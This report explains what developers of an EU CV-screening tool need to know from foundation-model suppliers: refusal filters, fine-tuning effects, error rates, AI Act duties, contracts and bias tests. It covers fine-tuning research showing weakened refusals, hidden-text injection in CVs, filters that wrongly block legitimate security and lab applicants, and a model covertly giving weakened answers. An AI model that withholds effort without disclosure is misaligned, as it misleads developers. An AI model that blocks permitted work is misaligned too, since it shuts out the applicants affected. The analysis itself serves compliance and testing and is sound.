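Safeguards against hackers can also affect a hiring tool. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that a blocked request returns a normal response with a refusal flag and usually the policy area that triggered the block. Legitimate security, life-science and machine-learning work can trigger the filters too. Suppose an applicant's CV describes malware she analysed for a bank. The filter blocks the request, and because the firm has switched on automatic retry, an older model scores her. The shortlist then mixes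 that score with Fable's scores for everyone else.

Each response includes the name of the model that answered, so a firm that records that field can tell when a substitute model scored an applicant. It could then use one model to rescore everyone who applied for that job. But Anthropic doesn't publish which model it retries with by default in each case, so a firm that wants to test the substitute in advance has to specify one itself.

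Another filter could affect the firm more often. Fable blocks requests to reproduce its internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in structured output as a common cause of these blocks. A firm that has to explain its scores might well ask for that field. It can ask for a short explanation and the supporting evidence instead, but if Anthropic hadn't told it about the filter, it would probably mistake the refusals for a fault.

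OpenAI varies the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra by account. It trained the model so that refusals can be made stricter for users the company flags as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Two developers using the same model could therefore get different refusals. OpenAI did not state there, or in its announcement two days earlier, whether it tells customers which setting applies to them. It warned that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action, but a task run through the API stops.

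The test results OpenAI published for Astra's hacking ability also came from the version with fuller cyber access, not the default one. That matters little to a recruitment firm, but a company that builds security software could buy the model because of results it can't reproduce.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a filter for requests about developing frontier AI models, and users who triggered it got a deliberately weakened answer without being told (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. After an outcry from researchers and developers, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. The secrecy did more harm than the small percentage suggests, because any developer who got a poor answer could wonder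 whether the model was weak or held back.

To know which version it has, a developer needs the exact model name, the filters on its access route and the subjects those filters cover. It also needs to know whether a blocked request fails, moves to another model or gets a weaker answer, and whether stricter rules apply to its account.

### What fine-tuning does to trained refusals

The screening firm may want to fine-tune a model on its own CVs. Doing so would leave the firm far below the threshold for becoming a supplier itself, but it could undo some of the original supplier's work on refusals.

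*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier evidence that fine-tuning can make models less safe. In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on harmless, general-purpose examples, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Other researchers found the same after fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data reduced safety far more, and in one case cut refusals of unsafe requests from 100% to about 1%.

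Fraser and colleagues then tested how consistent the effect is. They made 150 fine-tuned versions of two small open models, using only harmless data, and sent each version 440 unsafe requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers always made the models comply substantially more often, but the size of the increase varied. Two versions whose training differed only in its random starting point complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. The increase was much smaller when the researchers trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that new content matters more than the act of fine-tuning.

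Compliance does not always mean harm. For example, the automatic judge counted a harmless sentence from one of the fine-tuned models as compliance with a request for insults. The experiments also covered only small models and English requests.

Larger models show the effect too. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset substantially raised the harmfulness scores of three open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Versions that had some of their weights removed before fine-tuning scored only 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15, so a supplier may be able to make refusals more durable before release. *DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, a model's internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones,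 but the model was more inclined to comply.

Many developers download a model that someone else has fine-tuned, without knowing how it was done. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited 14 small models from two families, most of them public fine-tunes, on 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. The eight Llama derivatives scored on average 4.9 points lower for safety than the official instruction-trained model. One of the eight was Meta's raw model from before instruction training, and without it the average drop is 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. The Qwen derivatives showed no average loss of safety and mainly became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

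Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, so the averages don't describe a typical downloaded model. The spread of results is more informative because it shows that a developer can't predict the effect of fine-tuning from the averages. None of these studies examined hiring, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would make a screening tool more likely to obey an employer who tells it to mark down mothers. The firm would have to test that itself, on several fine-tuned versions if it can afford them.

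A supplier that offers fine-tuning through its API should say whether its filters still cover the customer's version, because a developer can't rely on a safeguard without knowing whether it applies. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was applying extra moderation to fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini, but they couldn't tell whether it acted during training or when the model answered.

### Two error rates for every filter

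Suppose customers send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 999 of the harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. The supplier could truthfully advertise "95% detection" without mentioning the harmless requests that the filter blocks. It could also advertise 99% accuracy, although a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Developers therefore need to know the share of harmful requests that the filter misses and the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

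Running two stages, as Anthropic does, reduces wrongful blocks but also lowers detection. If a probe sends 10% of harmless requests to a classifier, and the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of those, then 1% of harmless requests are blocked. But a harmful request is blocked only if both stages catch it. If the probe catches 98% and the classifier catches 97% of what reaches it, together they catch 95%.

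Nearly all of the screening firm's requests are harmless, so it cares most about wrongful blocks and needs to know which applicants they affect. If 2,000 of its 100,000 applicants work in cybersecurity or laboratories, the filter could block 20% of their CVs and 0.6% of everyone else's, and the average would still be about 1%. The firm would then be turning away a fifth of the applicants from those two fields because of a safeguard against weapons and hacking.

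Anthropic reports both kinds of error for Fable 5.1's own refusals, measured without its production filters. Through the API with no system prompt, the model gave a harmful response to 5.33% of harmful single requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the chat service, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, it gave a harmful response to 0.47% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests all touched on sensitive subjects, so the 0.34% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Developers can still learn from these figures that the chat service's instructions, which the API doesn't include, prevent many harmful responses.

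Developers get vaguer information about the filters. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber filter wrongly blocks requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch but is still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. AWS warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and advises customers to treat a refusal as a normal result. The firm can't tell from either statement how often requests involving documents like CVs would be refused.

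Developers can also infer something about how often Anthropic wrongly blocks requests from its billing rules. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, and explains that these fall in the categories where it measures few false positives: biology, AI development and internal reasoning. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity or general harms, presumably because it wrongly blocks more requests there. Anthropic evidently has the false-positive figures, and it should give them to developers.

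### What usage policies shift to developers

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice entitles developers to the supplier's acceptable use policy, but it has no row for the filters around the model, the subjects they cover or how often they make mistakes. Suppliers that sign the Code may therefore become more open about their rules for customers than about their safeguards. Wan and colleagues found a hint of this in 2025, when signatories scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

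A supplier can't see what an employer does with a shortlist, but a written usage policy gives the supplier grounds to cut off a customer who misuses the model. Anthropic's policy also sets requirements for high-risk uses, which is more helpful than a ban. However, rules often give developers a task without the facts they need to do it. The rules in this table are invented.

| Rule | What the firm now has to do | What it needs to know |
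|---|---|---|
| Do not use the model to discriminate unlawfully. | Show that its scores are fair | Results of the supplier's paired tests by age, sex and race |
| A qualified person must review decisions about employment. | Catch the model's mistakes | Which mistakes are most common, and in which documents |
| Do not try to bypass our safeguards. | Reword blocked requests without breaking the rule | Which subjects the filters cover, and how often they block harmless text |
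| You are responsible for testing the model for your use. | Everything else | What the supplier has already tested, and what it found |

The last rule is reasonable when the supplier also provides test results. Without them, a small firm has to search for weaknesses that the supplier may already have documented.

### A division-of-responsibility sheet

A supplier could list who does what on a single page for each model and route. The supplier would fill in the second and third columns once for all its customers, and each developer would fill in the last. The entries here are invented.

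| Safeguard | What the supplier does | What the supplier tells developers | What the screening firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to refuse to judge people by sex, race or health | The model refused 96% of 1,000 such instructions | Checks employers' instructions before they reach the model |
| Refusals after fine-tuning | Keeps its filters on for fine-tuned versions | After a trial on business documents, refusals fell from 96% to 88% | Repeats the tests after every fine-tune |
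| Filters | Screens requests about hacking and biological weapons | They catch 95% of harmful requests and block 1% of harmless ones, but 8% of harmless texts about security or laboratory work | Sends blocked CVs to a recruiter |
| Retry on another model | Names the model that answered | Which models may step in, and for which subjects | Scores everyone who applies for one job on the same model |
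| Hidden instructions | Trains the model to resist them | Success rates by type of document | Removes invisible text from CVs |
| Permissions | Nothing | It can't see or limit the firm's other software | Gives the model no access to email or past applications |
| Human review | Nothing | The errors that reviewers should look for | Has a recruiter read low-scoring CVs as well as the shortlist |
| Logging | Keeps requests for 30 days to detect abuse | Who can read them, and where it stores them | Records the model, version, score and any refusal for each applicant |

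The rows marked "Nothing" keep a developer from assuming the supplier has taken care of something. An empty cell in the last column shows the firm a job that nobody is doing. The sheet doesn't change who is legally responsible for the finished tool.

Suppliers may fear that a customer will treat a figure on the sheet as a promise and sue when its own results are worse. They can reduce that risk by presenting each figure as the result of a dated test under stated conditions. A policy that instead makes the customer responsible for everything protects the supplier but gives the customer no useful information.

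The firm also has to check that its own safeguards work together. A recruiter can't correct a wrongful block if the software drops the blocked CV from the list, or gives it a score of zero and puts it at the bottom. The tool has to show the CV as unscored, give the reason, and send it to a person for review before the employer closes the vacancy.

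## Handling updates, further requests and confidentiality

A division-of-responsibility sheet describes one version of a model on one date. After that, the supplier may retrain the model, change its filters and eventually withdraw it. Developers also raise questions that nobody anticipated.

### What signatories of the Code promise

The Transparency Chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice has three measures on documentation. Under Measure 1.1, suppliers update their documentation when relevant details change, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. Under Measure 1.2, they publish contact details so that developers and the AI Office can reach them, give developers the current documentation, and answer further questions within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Under Measure 1.3, they check the documentation's quality, keep it as evidence of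 compliance and protect it from unintended changes. These measures don't apply to suppliers that qualify for the open-source exemption.

Suppliers promise to keep old documentation, but developers can demand only the latest version, so the CV-screening firm will need its own dated copies if an authority asks in 2030 why it trusted the model in 2027. The retention periods also don't match. Article 18 of the AI Act makes the firm keep its compliance file for ten years after its own tool goes on sale, which will usually be later than the model's release.

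The duty to update covers only changes to information in the documentation. The developers' part of the Model Documentation Form has no row for performance or bias, so a supplier could retrain a model in a way that lowers older applicants' scores, and the firm might see only a new version name and release date.

### A request that is hard to refuse

For high-risk systems, Schnurr (2026) proposes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers should have to answer only requests that relate to a specific legal obligation, which is a narrower test than the Code's. He adds that a developer can reasonably ask for more about a component that strongly influences the product's risks. The screening firm can therefore ask for a lot, because the model produces every score, while a firm that uses the same model only to correct spelling in job adverts can ask for much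 less.

An invented request from the screening firm might look like this:

| Part of the request | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model and route | Version 4.1 through your API, without fine-tuning | The supplier can find the right test results |
| Use | Scores German and English CVs for office jobs. A recruiter decides. | The supplier can judge what is relevant |
| Obligation | We have to check our tool for bias and document its accuracy (Articles 9 to 15) | Shows why the firm needs the answer |
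| Question | Does the model rate a person lower when the CV shows an earlier graduation year? If you have tested this, please give the gap, sample size and margin. | Can be answered in two lines |
| Own work | In 1,000 pairs of CVs, we found a gap of 1.8 points out of 100 | The supplier can see that the firm isn't asking it to do the firm's job |
| Confidentiality | A rounded figure is enough. We will sign an agreement. | Removes the easiest reason to refuse |

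A request for all of a supplier's bias tests would be much easier to turn down. A supplier can lawfully refuse a request that goes beyond what the developer needs, and it can protect its intellectual property and trade secrets. In Schnurr's view, it can also decline to provide more than the state of the art supports. The Code doesn't define "exceptional circumstances" or require reasons for a refusal, but a useful refusal would give the reason and offer something less sensitive. For instance, the supplier could keep its test CVs secret and disclose the gap.

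The Code requires suppliers to provide information but does not clearly require them to run new tests, so "We have not tested this" is a legitimate answer. It is also useful, because the firm then knows not to wait for the supplier.

Schnurr worries that broad or speculative requests will flood suppliers and delay legitimate ones. This could easily happen. If 2,000 developers each sent a supplier ten questions a year, it would receive 80 every working day. But many would be duplicates, so the supplier could publish the answers or send them to every developer with a similar product.

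### Fixed versions, moving versions and retirement

Suppliers commonly offer a model under two kinds of name. A fixed name refers to a single version, or snapshot, whose weights stay the same until the supplier retires it. A moving name points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's API accepted both "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", a snapshot, and "gpt-4o", which the company redirected to newer versions.

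A model name that can point to different versions over time is risky for a tool that ranks people. Suppose the supplier switches versions while a vacancy is open, and the new version scores everyone four points higher. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average applicant who applies after the switch would rank above about 66% of those who applied before it. The firm should therefore use a fixed version and change it only between vacancies. The supplier can still change the filters around a fixed model, so the firm needs notice of those changes too.

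Suppliers eventually retire fixed versions. TecAdmin reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had promised to keep Claude Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027, which is 23 days before the rules for high-risk recruitment tools begin to apply. If the screening firm builds its compliance file around Fable 5.2, Anthropic could retire the model before the firm uses the file.

Retirement could also be what brings the firm under those rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the firm launches its tool before that date and the supplier withdraws the model in 2028, the firm has to replace the component that does the scoring. A regulator could well treat that as a significant design change, though the question is open.

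Knowing a model's earliest retirement date helps developers plan, but they also need a minimum notice period. The firm might need two weeks to get answers about the replacement model, three to test it, two to adjust its instructions and four for employers to review the results. That adds up to 11 weeks, so 60 days' notice would be too short.

### What a change note should report

The Commission's draft guidelines on foundation models expected suppliers to write new documentation for a distinct new model but only to update existing documents for a new version, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. A developer that receives an updated document still has to work out what changed, and a change note would save it that work. The entries below are invented.

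| Subject | Entry | What the screening firm should retest |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and dates | Version 4.2 is available from 1 September. We will retire 4.1 on 1 March. | Everything below, on both versions, before March |
| Training data | We added text up to June 2026. | Whether its test CVs could now be in the training data |
| Post-training | We trained the model to refuse more requests about health. | CVs that mention illness or psychiatric work |
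| Improvements | The model missed a fact in 7% of long documents, down from 11%. | A small sample of long CVs |
| Regressions | The model got a name or date wrong in 11% of German documents, up from 9%. | German CVs |
| Settings | The API now rejects requests that set the temperature. | Whether its software still works, and how much repeated scores differ |
| Filters | The filter for biology covers more subjects. | CVs from laboratory staff |
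| Gaps in testing | We did not compare how the two versions judge people. | Scores by age, sex and origin |

A supplier should report how many answers changed in each direction as well as the two averages. In the row on German documents, the two-point rise in errors could easily be chance if the supplier tested each version on a separate sample of 700 documents, because the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.1 points. But suppose the supplier gave both versions the same 700 documents, and 20 answers went from right to wrong while six went from wrong to right. The net rise is still 14 errors, or two points, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

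Developers shouldn't rely on a supplier's description of an update as minor. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle but had to withdraw it within days. Developers should rerun a core set of tests after every change and use the supplier's update note to decide which tests to add.

Schnurr distinguishes between information that suppliers send unprompted and information that developers request. Changes belong in the first group, as do problems discovered by other customers, because a developer can't ask about something it hasn't heard of. If one recruitment company reports that a sentence hidden in a CV raises scores, only the supplier can warn the others.

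Software could do some of this work if suppliers published the facts in a machine-readable format. The Linux Foundation has proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the outside components that went into an AI product, such as models and datasets. The firm's software could compare the old list with the new one and flag any differences. But Hong and colleagues point out that these lists track only direct dependencies, not the longer chains of influence their study traced. A list of components also can't show that a model has become worse at German.

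### Protecting trade secrets

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A supplier's method for combining reward signals probably meets all three conditions, but a model retirement date that it has announced to customers does not. Information about a model's weaknesses is harder to classify, and Schnurr notes that suppliers may consider performance data sensitive because competitors could use it.

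Article 53(1)(b) doesn't specify how to reconcile trade secrets with the duty to inform developers. The best way to reconcile them is to let suppliers limit, on grounds of secrecy, how much detail they give and to whom, but still require some explanation of the model's limitations.

Developers already have to keep this information confidential under the Act, but suppliers may still want an agreement that says which employees can read it, what happens to it when the contract ends, and what a leak would cost. The developer should insist on two exceptions, so that it can answer the authorities and tell its own customers about the limitations they need to know. For example, if the model often misreads German dates, employers must be told, even if they never learn how the supplier found out.

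Schnurr proposes three channels based on the information's sensitivity. Suppliers would publish general facts, share performance and testing details with developers in confidence, and show the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, only to regulators or a trusted third party. The third channel can reassure developers but can't help them design a product. For example, an auditor's statement that the supplier tested properly for age bias would not tell the screening firm whether to hide graduation years. Schnurr also acknowledges that a supplier cannot currently meet its duty to a developer by informing a regulator instead, though he thinks official guidance could allow it.

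### Written agreements under Article 25

From December 2027, Article 25 of the AI Act will add duties for companies that supply parts of recruitment tools and similar high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page includes several amendments from the Digital Omnibus.

One part of the Act covers companies that turn an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, such as an employer that starts using a general chat assistant to rank applicants. The employer then takes on the legal duties of the system's maker, and the original maker has to cooperate. Since the Omnibus, the Act specifies what this cooperation includes where relevant: technical documentation, "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. These are close to the items missing from the minimum list for developers. But the duty to cooperate applies to finished systems, so the screening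 firm, which rents a model and builds its own system, can't rely on it. The maker of a finished system can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

The firm has to use Article 25(4) instead. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, access and assistance the maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of components, which removes any doubt that the paragraph covers foundation models. It covers open-source ones too, although their suppliers may be exempt from Article 53(1)(b). It isn't obvious who would sign an agreement about a model that the firm simply downloaded.

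According to Legal 500, breaches of Article 25 can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Both companies have a duty to make an agreement, so the screening firm could in principle be fined because its supplier refused to sign one. Small companies face the lower of the two limits, which would be €60,000 for a firm with a turnover of €2 million.

An agreement should settle matters that the Code leaves open. Article 73 normally gives a firm that makes a high-risk system no more than 15 days to report a serious incident. If the supplier takes the full 14 days to answer a question, the firm would have one day left, so it needs an emergency contact and a much shorter deadline for the supplier's answers. The firm also needs to know what the supplier logs and when it will share copies because, as Schnurr points out, a company that uses a component through an API typically can't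 see the provider's logs.

Schnurr wants to let suppliers avoid Article 25(4), which contains no such exception, by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms. The idea resembles the Council's abandoned Article 4c. He would deny the exception to a supplier that had marketed the model for high-risk uses, or that knew of such a use and accepted it. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, although he alone is responsible for its conclusions. The exception would spare suppliers that don't want high-risk business, but it would also reward those that prefer not to know what their customers are building.

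### Standard terms and bargaining power

Schnurr's June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE still describes voluntary model terms for these agreements as something the AI Office may write. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Office was also still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

Other templates don't quite fit. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. These clauses are non-binding and meant for public bodies that buy AI systems, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* explains. If a city council used them to buy the screening tool, the firm might promise the council information that its own supplier has never promised the firm. SCL's *EU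 AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), drafted by a group of technology lawyers, includes a clause on third parties that supply the makers of AI systems.

A good template won't help a firm whose supplier refuses to negotiate, and the final Act left out Parliament's rule against unfair terms. The firm can complain to the AI Office if the supplier breaks its duties under Article 53, but a complaint won't get the firm a better contract.

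Suppliers have reasons to offer developers some commitments, since the new fines apply to them too and one standard annex for recruitment software would be cheaper than thousands of separate negotiations. Small developers could ask for the annex together through a trade association. In it, suppliers could promise advance notice of changes, a minimum period before they retire a model, a deadline for answering urgent questions, and permission for developers to tell employers about the model's limitations. Suppliers could do all this without revealing how they train their models.

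### When a reseller stands in between

A developer that reaches a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's supplier. Schnurr compares two ways of passing on information. In the first, which is closer to the wording of Article 25(4), the developer makes an agreement with every company whose components it uses. In the second, each company deals only with its direct supplier, so the screening firm would ask the cloud company, which would ask the model's supplier.

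Schnurr prefers the chain because developers often can't identify everyone upstream. He gives the example of an AI agent that analyses job applications using several models and outside data sources. The agent's maker may not know all the companies that supply them, and some of those companies may not know that the agent uses their services. A chain also relies on contracts that already exist.

The argument is weaker for the screening firm, which picked its model by name and knows who made it. A chain would also slow the answers, and each company in it could lose or simplify part of them. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely addresses the duties of companies further up the chain, so the cloud company might have no right to the information the firm wants.

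Article 53(1)(b) applies to developers who intend to integrate the model, whether or not they bought it directly from its supplier. A firm that gets a model through a cloud company can therefore send questions about the model to the contact point that the supplier publishes under the Code, and ask the cloud company about hosting, logs and monitoring. It should also ask the cloud company which versions it will keep and for how long, since the supplier's promises may not bind a reseller.

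### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under national laws based on it, people can claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers only use it online. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so an injured person might sue both a developer and the supplier of its model. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

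A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from a software update within its control or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, which gives suppliers and developers another reason to keep dated change notes and test results.

The screening firm faces less risk under the directive than a company that makes medical software. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Neither discrimination nor lost income is grounds for a claim on its own, so an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected would usually have to rely on employment and equality law.

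## Using the documentation to build a hiring tool

The CV-screening firm now has the supplier's documents, some answers to its questions and a written agreement, but it still has to prove that its own tool complies with the AI Act. Annex III classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 the firm must meet Articles 9 to 15 and keep a file containing the information listed in Annex IV.

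### A toolkit made with a bank

Punzi and colleagues worked with the software and compliance teams of Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, in three phases. They first agreed on terms and on one scenario, a recruitment system that reads CVs and scores applicants using another company's foundation model without fine-tuning it. They then split each legal provision into checklist items and wrote one to 22 questions about each item, revising them with the bank's staff. Finally, they compared the information a company would need with what suppliers must give it.

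A company has to satisfy every item on the checklist. The developers answer the questions with evidence, such as test reports, and the compliance team assesses it. The paper's simplified example covers the step where the system scores applicants.

| Question, shortened | Evidence with any model | Extra evidence with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| What risks to people's rights could scoring create? | Comparisons of scores across groups | Benchmark results |
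| Which parts of a CV does the company assume predict performance? | Instructions to the model; tests that remove parts of a CV | Analysis of which features matter most |
| What is the score meant to measure, and can the company see how the system computes it? | The supplier's model card; reasons for choosing the metrics | The scoring algorithm |
| Which patterns in the results signal a risk? | Logs, bias checks and automatic alerts | Regular benchmark tests |
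| Do the instructions for employers describe the data and its limits? | Languages and groups in the test data; the model card | Description of how the data was prepared |
| What helps recruiters interpret a score? | Interpretability methods applied to the results | Methods that trace a score to parts of the CV |
| What could go wrong if the supplier's model fails or changes? | Version control, fallbacks and monitoring | Internal tests after each change |

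The last column overstates how useful open models are. The firm could use an API to run benchmarks and to retest the model after a change. It needs the weights only for methods that read the model's internal numbers, and even those methods won't reveal who rated the answers in post-training.

Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Act and the Code of Practice don't give developers enough information, because the Code largely keeps the Act's division between what developers receive and what the authorities receive. Suppliers that don't sign the Code can choose other ways to show compliance, which gives them wide discretion over what to share. Written agreements could provide the missing information, and Punzi and colleagues want suppliers to state whether, and under what conditions, their models are suitable for high-risk systems.

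The paper draws its conclusion from the legal texts and doesn't record how suppliers respond to real requests. It gives the Code too much credit by saying that the Model Documentation Form records known limitations, when the form has no row for them. It may also overestimate how useful the authorities' file would be to a developer, since that file includes items such as energy use.

### Where the evidence comes from

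The table applies the toolkit's questions to the screening firm. "Supplier's package" means what the firm receives or can read without asking.

| Provision | What the firm needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Ways the model could harm applicants | Own tests; known weaknesses by further request |
| | Pass marks set before testing | Its own decision |
| Article 10, data | Test CVs that resemble those of real applicants | Own tests |
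| | Whether the test CVs were in the training data | Further request, or write new CVs |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | The model's name, version and technical requirements | Supplier's package |
| | What the score rewards | Own tests show the effects; nowhere for the model's reasons |
| | Accuracy for each group, in signed reports | Own tests |
| Article 12, logging | Which model answered each request | Supplier's package, if the API reports it |
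| | Whether a filter had changed that day | Further request; often nowhere |
| Article 13, information for deployers | Accuracy, limits and unsuitable uses | Own tests; supplier's usage policy |
| | Which differences between scores are too small to matter | Own tests |
| Article 14, human oversight | Mistakes that recruiters should look for | Further request; own tests |
| | A reliable account of why an applicant got a score | Nowhere |
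| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy figures for the finished tool | Own tests |
| | Whether hidden text raises scores | Own tests; open weaknesses by further request |
| | What happens when the model changes or fails | Retirement dates from the supplier; own tests of the fallback |

The supplier's package alone settles only two of the 16 rows. Most of the others need the firm's own tests, and several also need a further request.

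**Risk management.** The European Commission's *Article 9* page limits the duty to risks that a company can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information. It would be unwise for the firm to assume that this excludes hidden faults in a rented model, because choosing the model is a design decision. Punzi and colleagues treat the model's limited transparency and its updates as risks to analyse, so a supplier's refusal to answer a question belongs in the file. The firm also has to judge the remaining risk acceptable, which is hard if it can't measure that risk.

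The European Commission's *Article 10* page says that if a company develops a system without using techniques that involve training a model, the data rules cover only its test data. Punzi and colleagues and aai-institute's compliance guide, *Data Governance*, apply this to existing models used without further training. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) likewise argues that the firm doesn't have to document the supplier's training text and can rely on the supplier's documents and a written agreement. These readings aren't binding, and if the firm fine-tuned the model, Article 10 would also cover the CVs it used for training.

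The rule spares the firm an impossible task, but a supplier could use it to argue that the firm does not need to know about training data. The firm can answer that Article 10 still requires it to examine its test data for possible bias and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

The firm's test data must be representative and as free of errors as possible. If the firm uses past hiring decisions as the correct answers, it may approve a tool that repeats old prejudices, and Punzi and colleagues ask how a company has corrected for this. Real records of ethnicity or health would help with bias checks. The Omnibus added Article 4a as a legal basis for using such data, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The firm can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the tool on invented applicants.

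The firm must write its technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, including any pre-trained models from other companies and how the firm used them, the design choices, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends linking each design specification to the risks it addresses. Small firms may use a simplified form that the Commission has to provide, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The form will save a small firm some writing, but the firm will still need the supporting evidence.

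**Logging.** Punzi and colleagues want logs to record each request to the outside model, its answer and the model's version, so that an investigator can reconstruct how a score came about. They also suggest that replacing the model with a new version could count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

**Information for deployers.** Employers need to know which score differences are meaningful. Suppose the model's scores for the same CV vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two applicants' scores then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. If the tool scores one applicant at 74 and another at 71, it should show them as tied.

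**Human oversight.** Recruiters must be able to overrule the tool, and the firm must guard against their tendency to trust it too much. A written explanation from the model may make this worse. Punzi and colleagues warn that such explanations can be unreliable, and a recruiter who reads a fluent paragraph about "limited leadership experience" may stop checking the CV. The firm could test this by planting errors in a trial shortlist and counting how many the recruiters find.

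**Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The firm must declare its tool's accuracy in the instructions for employers, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page explains, and protect the tool against errors and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity, so the firm can't simply look up how much protection is enough. One attack Punzi and colleagues mention is white text hidden on a white page, which the firm can test by planting it in its own CVs.

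### A bias test with matched CVs

To look for bias, the firm can score matched pairs of CVs, as Gao and colleagues did by varying the names. They trace the method to a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) argues that employers who move to language models need such tests as much as before. Companies that sell the software also have reason to run them, since a US judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

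Making the pairs takes care. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight groups by race and sex, and gave men and women of the same group the same surname. A test with only one name per group might measure people's associations with that name rather than with the group. The names came from American records, so a firm in Germany needs its own list. It also has to match the job titles to the candidate's sex, because a male engineer is an *Ingenieur* and a female one an *Ingenieurin*.

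The screening firm's request to its supplier mentioned an age gap. The following example, with invented figures, shows how the firm could have found one. The firm writes pairs of CVs for office jobs. Both CVs in a pair list the same ten years of work, but one applicant graduated in 2015 and the other in 1995. The older applicant's CV omits the first 20 years of their career, and the model might react to that rather than to age, so the firm adds a line to both CVs saying that details of earlier posts are available on request.

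Article 9 requires the firm to choose its metrics and thresholds before it tests. The firm decides that the 95% range for the gap in shortlisting must lie within 3 percentage points of zero. The Act does not set a threshold, and passing the test would not protect the firm or an employer from a discrimination claim.

The number of pairs it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × d / m²

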